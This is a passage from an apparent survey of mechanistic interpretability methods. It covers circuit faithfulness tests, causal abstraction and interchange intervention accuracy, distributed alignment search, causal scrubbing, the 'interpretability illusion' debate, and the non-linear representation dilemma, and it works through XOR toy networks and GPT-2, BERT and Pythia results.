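The 87% figure depends on several choices about how to run the faithfulness test, which Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections, at the text positions that the circuit specifies. This version of the test best fits the original hypothesis, and its median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the model's did.

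The score fell when the replacement values came from single sentences instead of averages, and when Miller and colleagues ablated at every position in the text. It also depended on the order of the calculation. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took the percentage, but taking a percentage for each sentence and averaging those gives a much higher figure.

An average can also hide large errors that cancel out. If the model's logit difference is 4 on each of two sentences and the circuit's is 8 on one and 0 on the other, the average faithfulness is 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either sentence. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores for single sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

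They explain part of this sensitivity with a tiny model whose program they knew in advance. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that were "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every text of the same length. Swapping that connection's value between texts has no effect, so a swapping test leaves it out of the circuit. Setting the value to zero destroys the information, so a zero-ablation test includes it. Both results are valid, and the researcher has to decide whether tracking position is part of the task to be explained. Similarly, replacing GPT-2's activations with their average over sentences about other people preserves whatever makes it predict a name at all, while zero ablation removes it.

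This defence applies better to the choice between zero and an average than to the order of two arithmetic operations. It also does not show that published circuits are as small as they could be. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports statistical tests of six published circuits. For two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

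### Causal abstraction

A circuit consists of the parts of a network that matter, but the claim that GPT-2 "finds the repeated name and outputs the other one" describes an algorithm. Testing such a claim requires a precise relation between the algorithm's steps and the network's parts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) defines one by treating both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value based on the others. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value.

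An *alignment map*, written τ, translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. For the XOR network, it might translate "h2 is above 0" as "both inputs are on". The algorithm is then a *causal abstraction* of the network if two procedures always give the same result. In one, we intervene on the network, run it and translate what comes out. In the other, we translate the input and the intervention first, and then run the algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write this condition as

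τ(L with I ← i, run on x) = H with τ(I ← i), run on τ(x)

for every input x and every intervention I ← i. Here L is the network (the low-level model), H is the algorithm (the high-level model), and I ← i means setting the network values I to i.

Nobody can try every intervention on a real network, and a network trained on a hard task will rarely meet the condition perfectly. Researchers therefore usually test swaps and report the share that come out right. This is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA. Suppose the network values V stand for the algorithm's variable X, and there are n inputs. Then

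IIA = (1/n²) × the sum, over every base b and source s, of [τ(L with V ← V(s), run on b) = H with X ← X(s), run on τ(b)]

where V(s) and X(s) are the values that V and X take on the source, and the square bracket counts as 1 if the two sides are equal and 0 otherwise. An algorithm with an IIA of 90% gives the right result for nine swaps in ten. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop the general theory and bring swapping, circuit analysis and several other methods under it.

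### Thirty-two swaps in the XOR network

The XOR network is small enough to calculate IIA by hand. The textbook algorithm computes XOR as "OR and not AND", meaning that at least one input is on, but not both. In this example, h1 > 0 stands for OR and h2 > 0 stands for AND. Four base inputs, four source inputs and two units to swap give 32 swaps, which lead to only six different hidden states.

| Hidden state (h1, h2) after the swap | Number of swaps | Network's output y | Algorithm's output |
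|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | −2 | 0 |

For example, if the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 0), swapping in the source's h2 gives the hidden state (2, 0). The algorithm's OR is still true and its AND is now false, so the algorithm outputs 1, while the network outputs 2.

If y must equal the algorithm's output exactly, only the first three of the six rows match. They account for 20 of the 32 swaps, so the IIA is 62.5%. If we read any y above 0.5 as 1 and anything else as 0, all 32 swaps match and the IIA is 100%. A third reading takes y as 1 whenever it is not 0. The state (2, 0) then matches but (1, 1) and (0, 1) do not, so the IIA is 26 out of 32, or about 81%. All three readings agree on the four ordinary inputs, so nobody could choose between them by watching the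 network run normally.

Even the 62.5% match rate overstates how well the algorithm describes the network. In 16 of the 32 swaps, the source value equals the value it replaces, so the swap changes nothing and the algorithm cannot fail. Of the 16 swaps that do change an activation, only 4 match exactly.

The algorithm "count the inputs that are on, then subtract twice AND" matches the network exactly in all 32 swaps if h1 stands for the count and h2 for AND, but it almost restates the formula y = h1 − 2·h2. A reader learns more from "OR and not AND", which uses fewer ideas but passes only if the output is read coarsely. So anyone who reports an IIA of 100% should also state how they translated the output. The coarse reading is acceptable to someone who uses the network only to decide between yes and no, but if another program uses y in a sum, a 2 in place of a 1 is an error.

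No alignment map can rescue the earlier explanation with two separate checks, because the hidden layer does not distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1).

All 12 exact mismatches are in hidden states that no pair of 0s and 1s can produce. The swaps create these states by combining h1 from one input with h2 from another. The mismatches are the only information the swaps add to the original four rows, though one might excuse the algorithm for them because the network never reaches these states unaided. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with the same problem in larger networks, where a swap can produce activations unlike any that arise naturally.

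### Searching for the alignment

In the XOR network we could guess what each hidden unit stood for. In a trained network, a variable may be spread across many units, and a single unit may help to represent several variables. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that computes AND from two inputs:

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The network outputs yes if h1 + h2 is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The obvious algorithm stores each input and then checks whether both are on. Suppose h1 stands for the first input, and we copy its value from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). The algorithm now has both inputs on and outputs yes, but the network has h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 0.94, which sum to 1.54, so it outputs no.

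The problem is that each hidden unit mixes the two inputs, not that the algorithm is wrong. The axes are rotated by 20 degrees, and rotating them back gives the coordinates 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2, which equals x1, and 0.94·h2 − 0.34·h1, which equals x2. If we swap the first of these coordinates and then return to the original axes, the network correctly outputs yes. Every other swap also gives the correct output.

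*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds such a rotation automatically.

1. Train a network on the task, then freeze its weights.
2. Write down a candidate algorithm, and choose a layer and the number of coordinates that will stand for each variable.
3. Make a set of examples, each consisting of a base, one or more sources, the variables to swap and the output that the algorithm gives after the swap.
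4. For each example, run the network on the base and the sources, and rotate the activations in the chosen layer. Copy the chosen coordinates from the sources into the base, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the difference. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times.
6. Calculate the IIA with the finished rotation.

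Only the rotation changes during the search. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes the reverse procedure, which keeps the map fixed and trains the network until it has the structure of the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. For this algorithm, DAS found a rotation of the first hidden layer with an IIA of 100%. A search through alignments with groups of whole units reached only 60%, where guessing gives about 50%. They measured these scores on the same data they used to find the rotations. However, among the other algorithms they tried, one that stored the identity of the first object scored close to chance, which suggests that the search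 could not make just any algorithm fit.

They then tested whether the coordinates for "the first two are equal" contained the identity of the first object. A second rotation failed to find it there, so the network seems to represent the equality itself. They got a different result for BERT, a language model that they studied on pairs of sentences such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". The proposed algorithm works out whether one word entails the other, and reverses the answer if the sentences contain "not". DAS again found an IIA of 100%, but a second rotation split the coordinates for "entails" almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of about 97%. BERT had stored the two words themselves, and copying both words also copies the relation between them. "Entails" was therefore a misleading name for the variable,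 although the IIA of 100% was accurate.

As a check, the researchers applied distributed alignment search (DAS) to networks with random weights, which performed the equality task at chance. DAS could not raise the interchange intervention accuracy in small networks. It could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because there was more accidental structure to search through. A later proof shows that the test becomes trivial if the map can take any form. DAS allows only rotations, which is a strong restriction by comparison.

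DAS still requires the researcher to decide how many coordinates each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns this number as well and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

### Causal scrubbing

At about the same time, researchers at Redwood Research developed another procedure, *causal scrubbing*, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. In this procedure, a hypothesis specifies what information is present at each part of the network and how the network combines it, which implies that some differences between activations do not matter. To test the hypothesis, researchers replace each activation with a randomly chosen one that is equivalent under the hypothesis, and check whether the network still behaves as it did.

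In the XOR network, "OR and not AND" implies that only whether h1 > 0 and whether h2 > 0 matters. On the input (0, 1), we may therefore take h1 from any input with at least one 1, which gives 1, 1 or 2, and h2 from any input other than (1, 1), which always gives 0. The output is then 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3. On (1, 1), the output is −1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. On (0, 0), it is always 0. Averaged over the four inputs, the output is exactly right two thirds of the time, and always right if we read anything above 0.5 as 1. The two procedures lead to the same conclusions about the algorithm and its dependence on how we read the output.

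Under the false hypothesis that h2 doesn't matter, we can replace h2 with its value on any of the four inputs. Doing so lowers the share of correct outputs to 69%, even on the coarse reading and with h1 left unchanged.

Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the output unchanged, while an IIA test also includes swaps that should change it. If a hypothesis implies that every difference between inputs matters, it allows no replacements, so it passes causal scrubbing automatically. A good scrubbing score therefore means little unless the hypothesis allowed many replacements.

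Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies the method to a small language model that continues repeated patterns in text, and to a model that decides whether the brackets in a sequence are balanced. Researchers used the results to refine their explanations of both models. The computation required is a serious obstacle for larger models, because the full procedure treats every path from input to output separately and, as Miller and colleagues point out, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

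### Swaps that open an inactive pathway

Makelov and colleagues argue that a swap can have exactly the effect that an explanation implies even though the network never normally produces its output in that way. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. From the input x it computes three hidden values, which we can call a, b and c:

a = x, b = 0, c = x

y = 0·a + 2·b + 1·c

The output always equals x, and the information travels through c. The value a also equals x, but it has no effect on the output, like the extra unit h3 in the XOR network. The value b would affect the output, but it is always 0. Makelov and colleagues call a *disconnected* and b *dormant*.

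If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, copying c from the source makes the output 5. Copying only a or only b leaves the output at 1. But DAS swaps values along directions that can combine several units, such as the direction that points equally along a and b. The base has the hidden values (1, 0, 1) and the source has (5, 0, 5). Replacing the base's component along this direction with the source's adds 2 to both a and b, so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The swap produces the source's output without changing c, because a differs between the inputs and the swap turns that difference into a change in b, which affects the output.

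Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names in layer 8's block of ordinary units (as opposed to attention heads). Wang and colleagues had found that this block contributed little to the task. For comparison, they also searched the residual stream, the running total that every part of the model adds its output to and later parts read from. The table gives the average percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference disappears, and above 100% it reverses.

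| Values swapped | Block of units in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, the disconnected part is the part that the name movers do not read, and the three swaps have similar effects. In the block of units, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole block slightly strengthens the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction in the residual stream is real and the one in the block is an illusion.

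Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They take the test that removes a direction's disconnected part and apply it to c, the value that carries the information in the copying network. Part of the direction along c is also disconnected, because raising c by 2 and lowering b by 1 leaves the output unchanged. They calculate that the swap gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5 once that part is removed, so the test would rule out the one direction that everyone accepts.

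This calculation depends on whether a direction is restored to full length after part of it is removed. Wu and colleagues swap along the shortened direction. Makelov and colleagues restore its length, which makes the output 5, so c passes. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes when its length is restored, and when shortened it gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the result for c. The test therefore cannot separate the two directions in this network under either convention, and the reply is right that the example does not support the test. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles of the two directions.

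In their reply, Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that inputs move a layer's activations only within a limited region, which usually extends partly along directions that later layers ignore. They regard the effects of these directions as facts about how the network represents things, which a good method should discover.

Finally, they argue that DAS had found nothing in the block of units. Its IIA there was at most 4.2%, on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time, while their own work on Alpaca had reached around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, pointing out that several parts of the model contribute to the choice of name, so one part could matter a lot without being able to reverse the answer alone. Makelov and colleagues also report the same pattern for factual recall, where the swaps did change the answer. Swapping along a direction in a single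 block could make a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or swapped the whole block.

Much of the dispute is about which claim the swap supports. It is true that if someone swapped this direction, the model would tend towards the other name, and Woodward's account counts that as explanatory information. The claim that this block carries the order of the names when the model runs normally is a different one, and the −8% is evidence against it. The block could contain two representations of the order that usually cancel out, in which case swapping one of them would reveal something real. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible, but find it implausible that such pairs exist in every block where they would expect the effect. They also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and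 could still find a direction that changed the model's behaviour, with an even stronger effect than before, although training had not put that direction there.

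## Why a causal test can pass many explanations

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for an algorithm's variables only among rotations of a layer's activations. But the definition of causal abstraction allows any function as the alignment map between network states and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, nearly any network passes the causal test for any algorithm that solves the same task.

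This problem is called the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps, such as rotations, may miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, but if they allow every map, every algorithm passes and they learn nothing from the result.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem is about the kind of swap used to measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). If an algorithm and a network meet five assumptions, there is a reversible map under which every swap gives the output the algorithm predicts.

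1. One can list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations makes the network choose that output without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
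5. The network already gives the right output for every input.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for large language models. They prove that a transformer, the usual kind of language model, almost certainly meets the second assumption when its weights are random, if we treat its numbers as exact. The XOR network does not meet it, which is why no map could make the explanation with two separate checks pass the test.

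The proof constructs a map that gives each hidden state a new code, in which any one coordinate is enough to identify the state. This is possible because a coordinate can be any real number. The coordinate that stands for a variable therefore contains that variable's value, along with everything else about the input. A swap combines coordinates from different inputs and produces a code that no ordinary input has. The map can send this code back to any unused hidden state, so we choose one from which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Such states are always available because slightly different activations usually lead to the same output.

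We can do this by hand if we add the idle unit h3 = x1 to the XOR network again. The hidden layer now distinguishes all four inputs, but the output is still h1 − 2·h2. We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 0 to 3, and give input n the code (n, n, n). The first number represents the check "only x1 is on", which succeeds if the number is 2. The second represents the check "only x2 is on", which succeeds if the number is 1. The third is unused. Here are four of the swaps.

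| Base | Source | Check swapped | New code | Algorithm's output | Hidden state we assign | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | x1 alone | (2, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 2) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | x2 alone | (1, 3, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 3) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | x2 alone | (2, 1, 2) | 1 | (1, 0, 4) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | x1 alone | (0, 2, 2) | 0 | (0, 0, 5) | 0 |

There are again 32 swaps. Eight replace a number with itself, and the other 24 each produce a different new code. We can give each new code its own hidden state because h3 can take any value without affecting the output. The IIA is then 100%, even if the outputs must match exactly.

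Yet the network does not use the two checks. Its output depends only on h1 and h2, and neither unit records which input was on. To build the map, we had to run the algorithm ourselves on every new code and record its answer. We needed the network only for a supply of states that output 0 and a supply that output 1.

### The rock and the wall

Philosophers have made a similar argument about computation in general. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton without inputs, a machine that moves through a fixed set of states according to a rule. A rock, for example, is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so if the automaton goes through the states A, B and A in three seconds, we can let A stand for "the rock's state in the first or third second" and B for its state in the second. The rock then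 goes through A, B and A. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle suggested that the molecules in the wall behind him moved in some pattern with the same structure as the word processor WordStar. He concluded that observers assign computation to objects and that it is not a physical property of them.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. To implement an automaton, an object must also be one that would have made the right transitions from states it never entered. Chalmers showed that this requirement is still too weak, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet it for any automaton without inputs. He therefore proposed describing computations as automata whose states have several parts. Each part of a state must correspond to a separate part of the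 object, and the object's parts must have the right causal connections between them.

A swap tests what the network would have done in another state, so causal abstraction already includes Chalmers's first requirement. The theorem shows that this requirement does not prevent trivial results in neural networks either. Its proof works by breaking his second requirement, that each variable have its own units, since every coordinate of the new code depends on all the units in a layer. If each variable did need its own units, the network's weights would determine the outcome of a swap, and we could not choose it. The parallel with Putnam's rock is inexact because the theorem requires the network to solve the task, and the rock has no task.

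### What the maps fitted in practice

A map may exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map and tested them on swaps they had not trained on. The simplest kind assigned whole units to variables, the second was linear, as in DAS, and the most flexible was a reversible neural network whose size the researchers could adjust.

The first task, taken from the original DAS experiments, was to compare two pairs of objects. With linear maps, the IIA of the algorithm that checks each pair separately fell substantially in the third hidden layer. With flexible maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the kind of map. A researcher who used only linear maps might have concluded that the network computes the two equalities early and no longer keeps them in a usable form. The most complex map reached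 an IIA of over 80% even in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

One algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and compares the objects afterwards, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The map was probably too small, in which case the result does not contradict the theorem. A map trained on 1,000 swaps fitted more than 99% of them, but one trained on 1.28 million never fitted more than 55%. The researchers checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same hidden state, so the network had not lost the information. But states for inputs with the same pair of equalities lay very close together, which made the objects' identities hard to separate. The low score therefore does not rule out the algorithm for larger maps.

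Another experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers knew, because they had trained the networks to use it. The task was to decide whether

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

is true, where P, Q and R each say that two objects are equal. The same answer comes from "Q and (P or R)", which has different intermediate steps. For a network trained to compute the two bracketed "and" statements, linear maps gave the right algorithm an IIA of about 100% and the other one about 75%. For a network trained on the alternative, the wrong algorithm scored about 65%. Flexible maps nearly eliminated the difference in both cases.

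The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. Their algorithm stores whether the person who acts is the first or the second one named, then outputs the other name. Only the two larger of the four model sizes learned the task. Flexible maps aligned the algorithm with untrained models of every size at an IIA of about 100%. They also aligned it with the two smaller models after full training, though less well than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder to reach.

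The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task. If a model answers an ordinary sentence wrongly, replacing a value with itself leaves the answer wrong, so no map can make every swap succeed. Swaps between two different sentences can still succeed, because the map can put the model into a state that leads to the right name, even if the model never reaches that state by processing a sentence. A high IIA may therefore show that a map can produce the right behaviour in a model that lacks it.

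Low scores can mislead too. The map for the smallest model performed poorly for thousands of training steps, then improved suddenly. The researchers also tried five versions of the largest model, which other researchers had trained from different random starting points. They never found a good map for one of these, although that version had learned the task. They attribute this to a poorly tuned search.

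### Limits on the map

The obvious fix is to allow only linear maps. This assumes that networks store each variable along fixed directions in their activations, which researchers call the *linear representation hypothesis*. Assigning whole units to variables assumes further that these directions are those of single units. The evidence from the Pythia task somewhat favours linear maps. In the largest model, their IIA rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did, while a large flexible map scored near 100% from the start. But the IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. The networks trained to use a known algorithm are weaker evidence than they seem, because the training made them store each variable in its own units, which guaranteed that a linear map would be suitable.

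Other networks may be harder for DAS to handle. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found days of the week arranged in a circle in a language model's activations, numbers arranged in a helix, and sequences stored non-linearly in recurrent networks (an older design that processes its input step by step). DAS would have trouble with a variable that no flat subspace isolates. A circle need not be such a case, because it lies in a plane and a rotation can give that plane two coordinates.

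Linear maps can also pass a false explanation. The output of the XOR network with the idle unit is h1 − 2·h2, which we can rewrite as

y = (h3 − h2) + (h1 − h2 − h3)

because h3 cancels. On the four ordinary inputs, the first bracket is 1 only if x1 is on alone, and the second is 1 only if x2 is on alone. The brackets correspond to perpendicular directions in the hidden layer, so a rotation can give each of them a coordinate. If we swap these coordinates, the network's output equals the prediction of the two-check explanation in 30 of the 32 swaps. The exceptions are the two swaps that make both checks succeed, which give 2 instead of 1. If any output above 0.5 counts as 1, the IIA is 100%. With whole units as variables, the textbook algorithm "OR and not AND" matched exactly in only 20 of 32 swaps.

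Another option is to allow non-linear maps but limit their complexity. This assumes that the information a network uses is easier to extract than information it contains but doesn't use. The Pythia results fit this assumption, because simpler maps became sufficient as training went on. But the theory of causal abstraction has no threshold for how complex a map may be, so researchers have to choose one.

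Probes, the simple classifiers that predict a concept from a network's activations, have the same problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a powerful probe could learn a linguistic task by itself. Their control task gives each word a random label that the probe must learn. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy but also learns the random labels with 92% accuracy, the 5-point difference is weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech. A probe that scored 95% and 70% would be more informative, despite its lower accuracy on parts of speech.

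Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) took the opposite view in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Activations cannot contain more information about a sentence than the sentence itself, and they contain just as much if the network has lost none. To measure how much they contain, we should therefore use the most accurate probe we can find. A weak probe measures how easy the information is to extract. The two sides were partly answering different questions, and neither settled how complex a probe should be. Voita and Titov (2020) proposed treating that choice as one of description length, the number of bits needed to describe the labels with the probe's help.

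Researchers can also apply control tasks to alignment maps, and *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) did something similar for several intervention methods. If a map fits an arbitrary target just as well as it fits the proposed algorithm, its fit is no evidence for the algorithm. The comparison assumes that the variables a network uses are easier to fit than arbitrary ones. It also can't show which of two sensible algorithms is right if both are easy to fit.

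Another repair is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to find it. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed on the untrained model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. The linear map also did reasonably well on the trained model. This repair assumes that a network stores a variable the same way for all the inputs in question, so that a map that works for Juana also works for names that weren't used to find it.

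This repair has the clearest evidence of any that it can distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, but it does not always identify the right algorithm. In the experiment with P, Q and R, the flexible maps passed on swaps not used to fit them, for both the wrong algorithm and the right one. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the kind of map case by case, based on what there is reason to believe about how the network stores information. That advice is sensible, but it makes the causal test depend on a belief that the test cannot establish.

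### Counting the explanations of one small network

Many explanations can pass a causal test even when researchers assign whole units to variables. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each.

Researchers commonly use two strategies to explain a network. Some find a circuit first and then work out what its parts do. Others propose an algorithm first and then search for it in the network. In both strategies, each step may have more than one answer.

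| Question | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|
| Which circuit does the task? | 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own |
| What do the units in a given circuit compute? | About 536 consistent readings per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network use? | Both of the algorithms tested had placements with an IIA of 100% |
| Where in the network is a given algorithm? | 159 perfect placements for the two algorithms together |

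Méloux and colleagues tested each circuit by deleting everything outside it and running what remained. They interpreted a circuit by assigning a logic gate such as AND or OR to each unit, layer by layer, so that the gates fit the activations. This gave 45,543 combinations of a circuit and an interpretation, counting interpretations that differed only by swapping the labels 0 and 1 as one.

In the original XOR network, the unit h1 takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, and we can read it in two ways. It means "at least one input is on" if 1 and 2 both count as true, or "the inputs differ" if only 1 does. Both readings fit all four inputs, but a swap rules out the second, which implies that h1 alone determines the output and h2 is unnecessary. If we copy h1 from (1, 0) into (1, 1), the output should then be 1, but the network outputs −1. Many of the 45,543 readings may be as easy to reject, because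 the search that found them did not require them to hold under interventions. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed every swap.

As the size of the hidden layers increased from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

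These networks had far more capacity than they needed, so they could contain redundant mechanisms. The function they computed had only four possible inputs, which gave an explanation few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to four gates. A large language model performs many tasks with the same units, so there might be fewer alternative explanations for each task. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would solve the problem, since one extra unit is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

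### Two accounts of the same kind of network

Researchers have also reached conflicting explanations without trying to. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Several teams studied small networks that take two operations from a group and output the single operation equivalent to doing one after the other.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) argues that the networks represent each operation as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) argues that the networks instead rely on cosets. When the operations are rearrangements, one coset is the set of all operations that move object 1 to place 3. Both papers support their accounts with interventions.

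The accounts overlap because the entries of a matrix can record which cosets a rearrangement belongs to. A rearrangement can be written as a matrix with a 1 in row 3, column 1 if it moves object 1 to place 3, and a 0 there otherwise. Each entry then records whether the rearrangement belongs to a particular coset. Multiplying two such matrices combines these facts. If one rearrangement moves object 1 to place 3 and the next moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, together they move object 1 to place 5. The networks can also use other matrices, which are less directly connected to cosets.

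In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) re-examined the networks. They found structure in the weights that neither earlier team had described, and offered an account that drew on both earlier ones. They also tried to use each account to prove how accurate the networks were. For rearrangements of five objects, their account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, while the earlier accounts gave no useful guarantee.

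In this case, much of the conflict came from incomplete explanations, and a stricter standard helped researchers improve them. But this does not resolve the problem Méloux and colleagues raised, because their rival explanations were complete by the standards they tested. The new account also gave no strong guarantee for more than half of the networks. Those networks may work differently, or it may be harder to prove things about them.

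### Whether there must be one explanation

Pluralist philosophers of science accept that one phenomenon can have several good explanations. For example, descriptions of the XOR network at Marr's three levels do not conflict. Méloux and colleagues anticipated this answer. They fixed the behaviour and the level of description in advance, and counted explanations as conflicting if they named different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

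It is less clear that two explanations conflict when they locate a mechanism in different places, because the network may contain two copies of it. An explanation has to include both copies to pass the completeness test that Wang and colleagues applied to GPT-2.

A pragmatist answers that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues think this resolves the dispute over whether DAS produces illusions, because a direction that reliably changes the output is useful even if the network does not normally use it. They also point out that physicists use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

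The comparison with physics works only if the rival explanations agree about the result of every intervention on the network, and for the XOR network with the idle unit they do not. Suppose we copy only h3 from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (0, 0). The bracket h3 − h2 becomes 1, so under the rotation the check for "x1 alone" succeeds. The explanation with two checks therefore predicts an output of 1, but the network still outputs 0. The 32 swaps did not reveal this because they always moved a whole coordinate of the rotated layer, never h3 by itself.

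A pragmatist can therefore accept either explanation for the swaps that researchers have tested, but not for every change an engineer might make. This gives us a reason to care about rival explanations even if there isn't always exactly one true account. We should try any intervention for which two explanations predict different effects. If their predictions agree for every intervention we care about, choosing between them makes no practical difference for those interventions.

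### Comparing networks without explaining them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask the more limited question of whether two networks share an interpretation, even if nobody can say what it is. They call this relation *interpretive equivalence*. If a small model and a large one share an interpretation, an explanation of the small one might also apply to the large one, which could save work.

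Under one definition, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This avoids choosing a single explanation for each network, but it still requires a limit on alignment maps. If any map is allowed, every network implements every suitable algorithm, and all interpretations become equivalent.

Nobody can list all the networks that implement an interpretation, so the practical test uses a sample. The researchers create variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Activations count as similar if a linear formula can convert one set into the other with little error.

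If the two networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should be the closer match only about half the time. Each of n rounds makes this comparison once in each direction. If s is the number of times that the own variant is at least as close, the score, called *congruity*, is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

The score is 1 when the own variant wins half of the comparisons (s = n) and 0 when it wins all of them (s = 2n).

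Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count, and they made 100 networks for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, but 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The score therefore reflected degrees of similarity as well as exact matches. This test is their best evidence, because they knew which algorithm each network used and had varied the networks' architectures.

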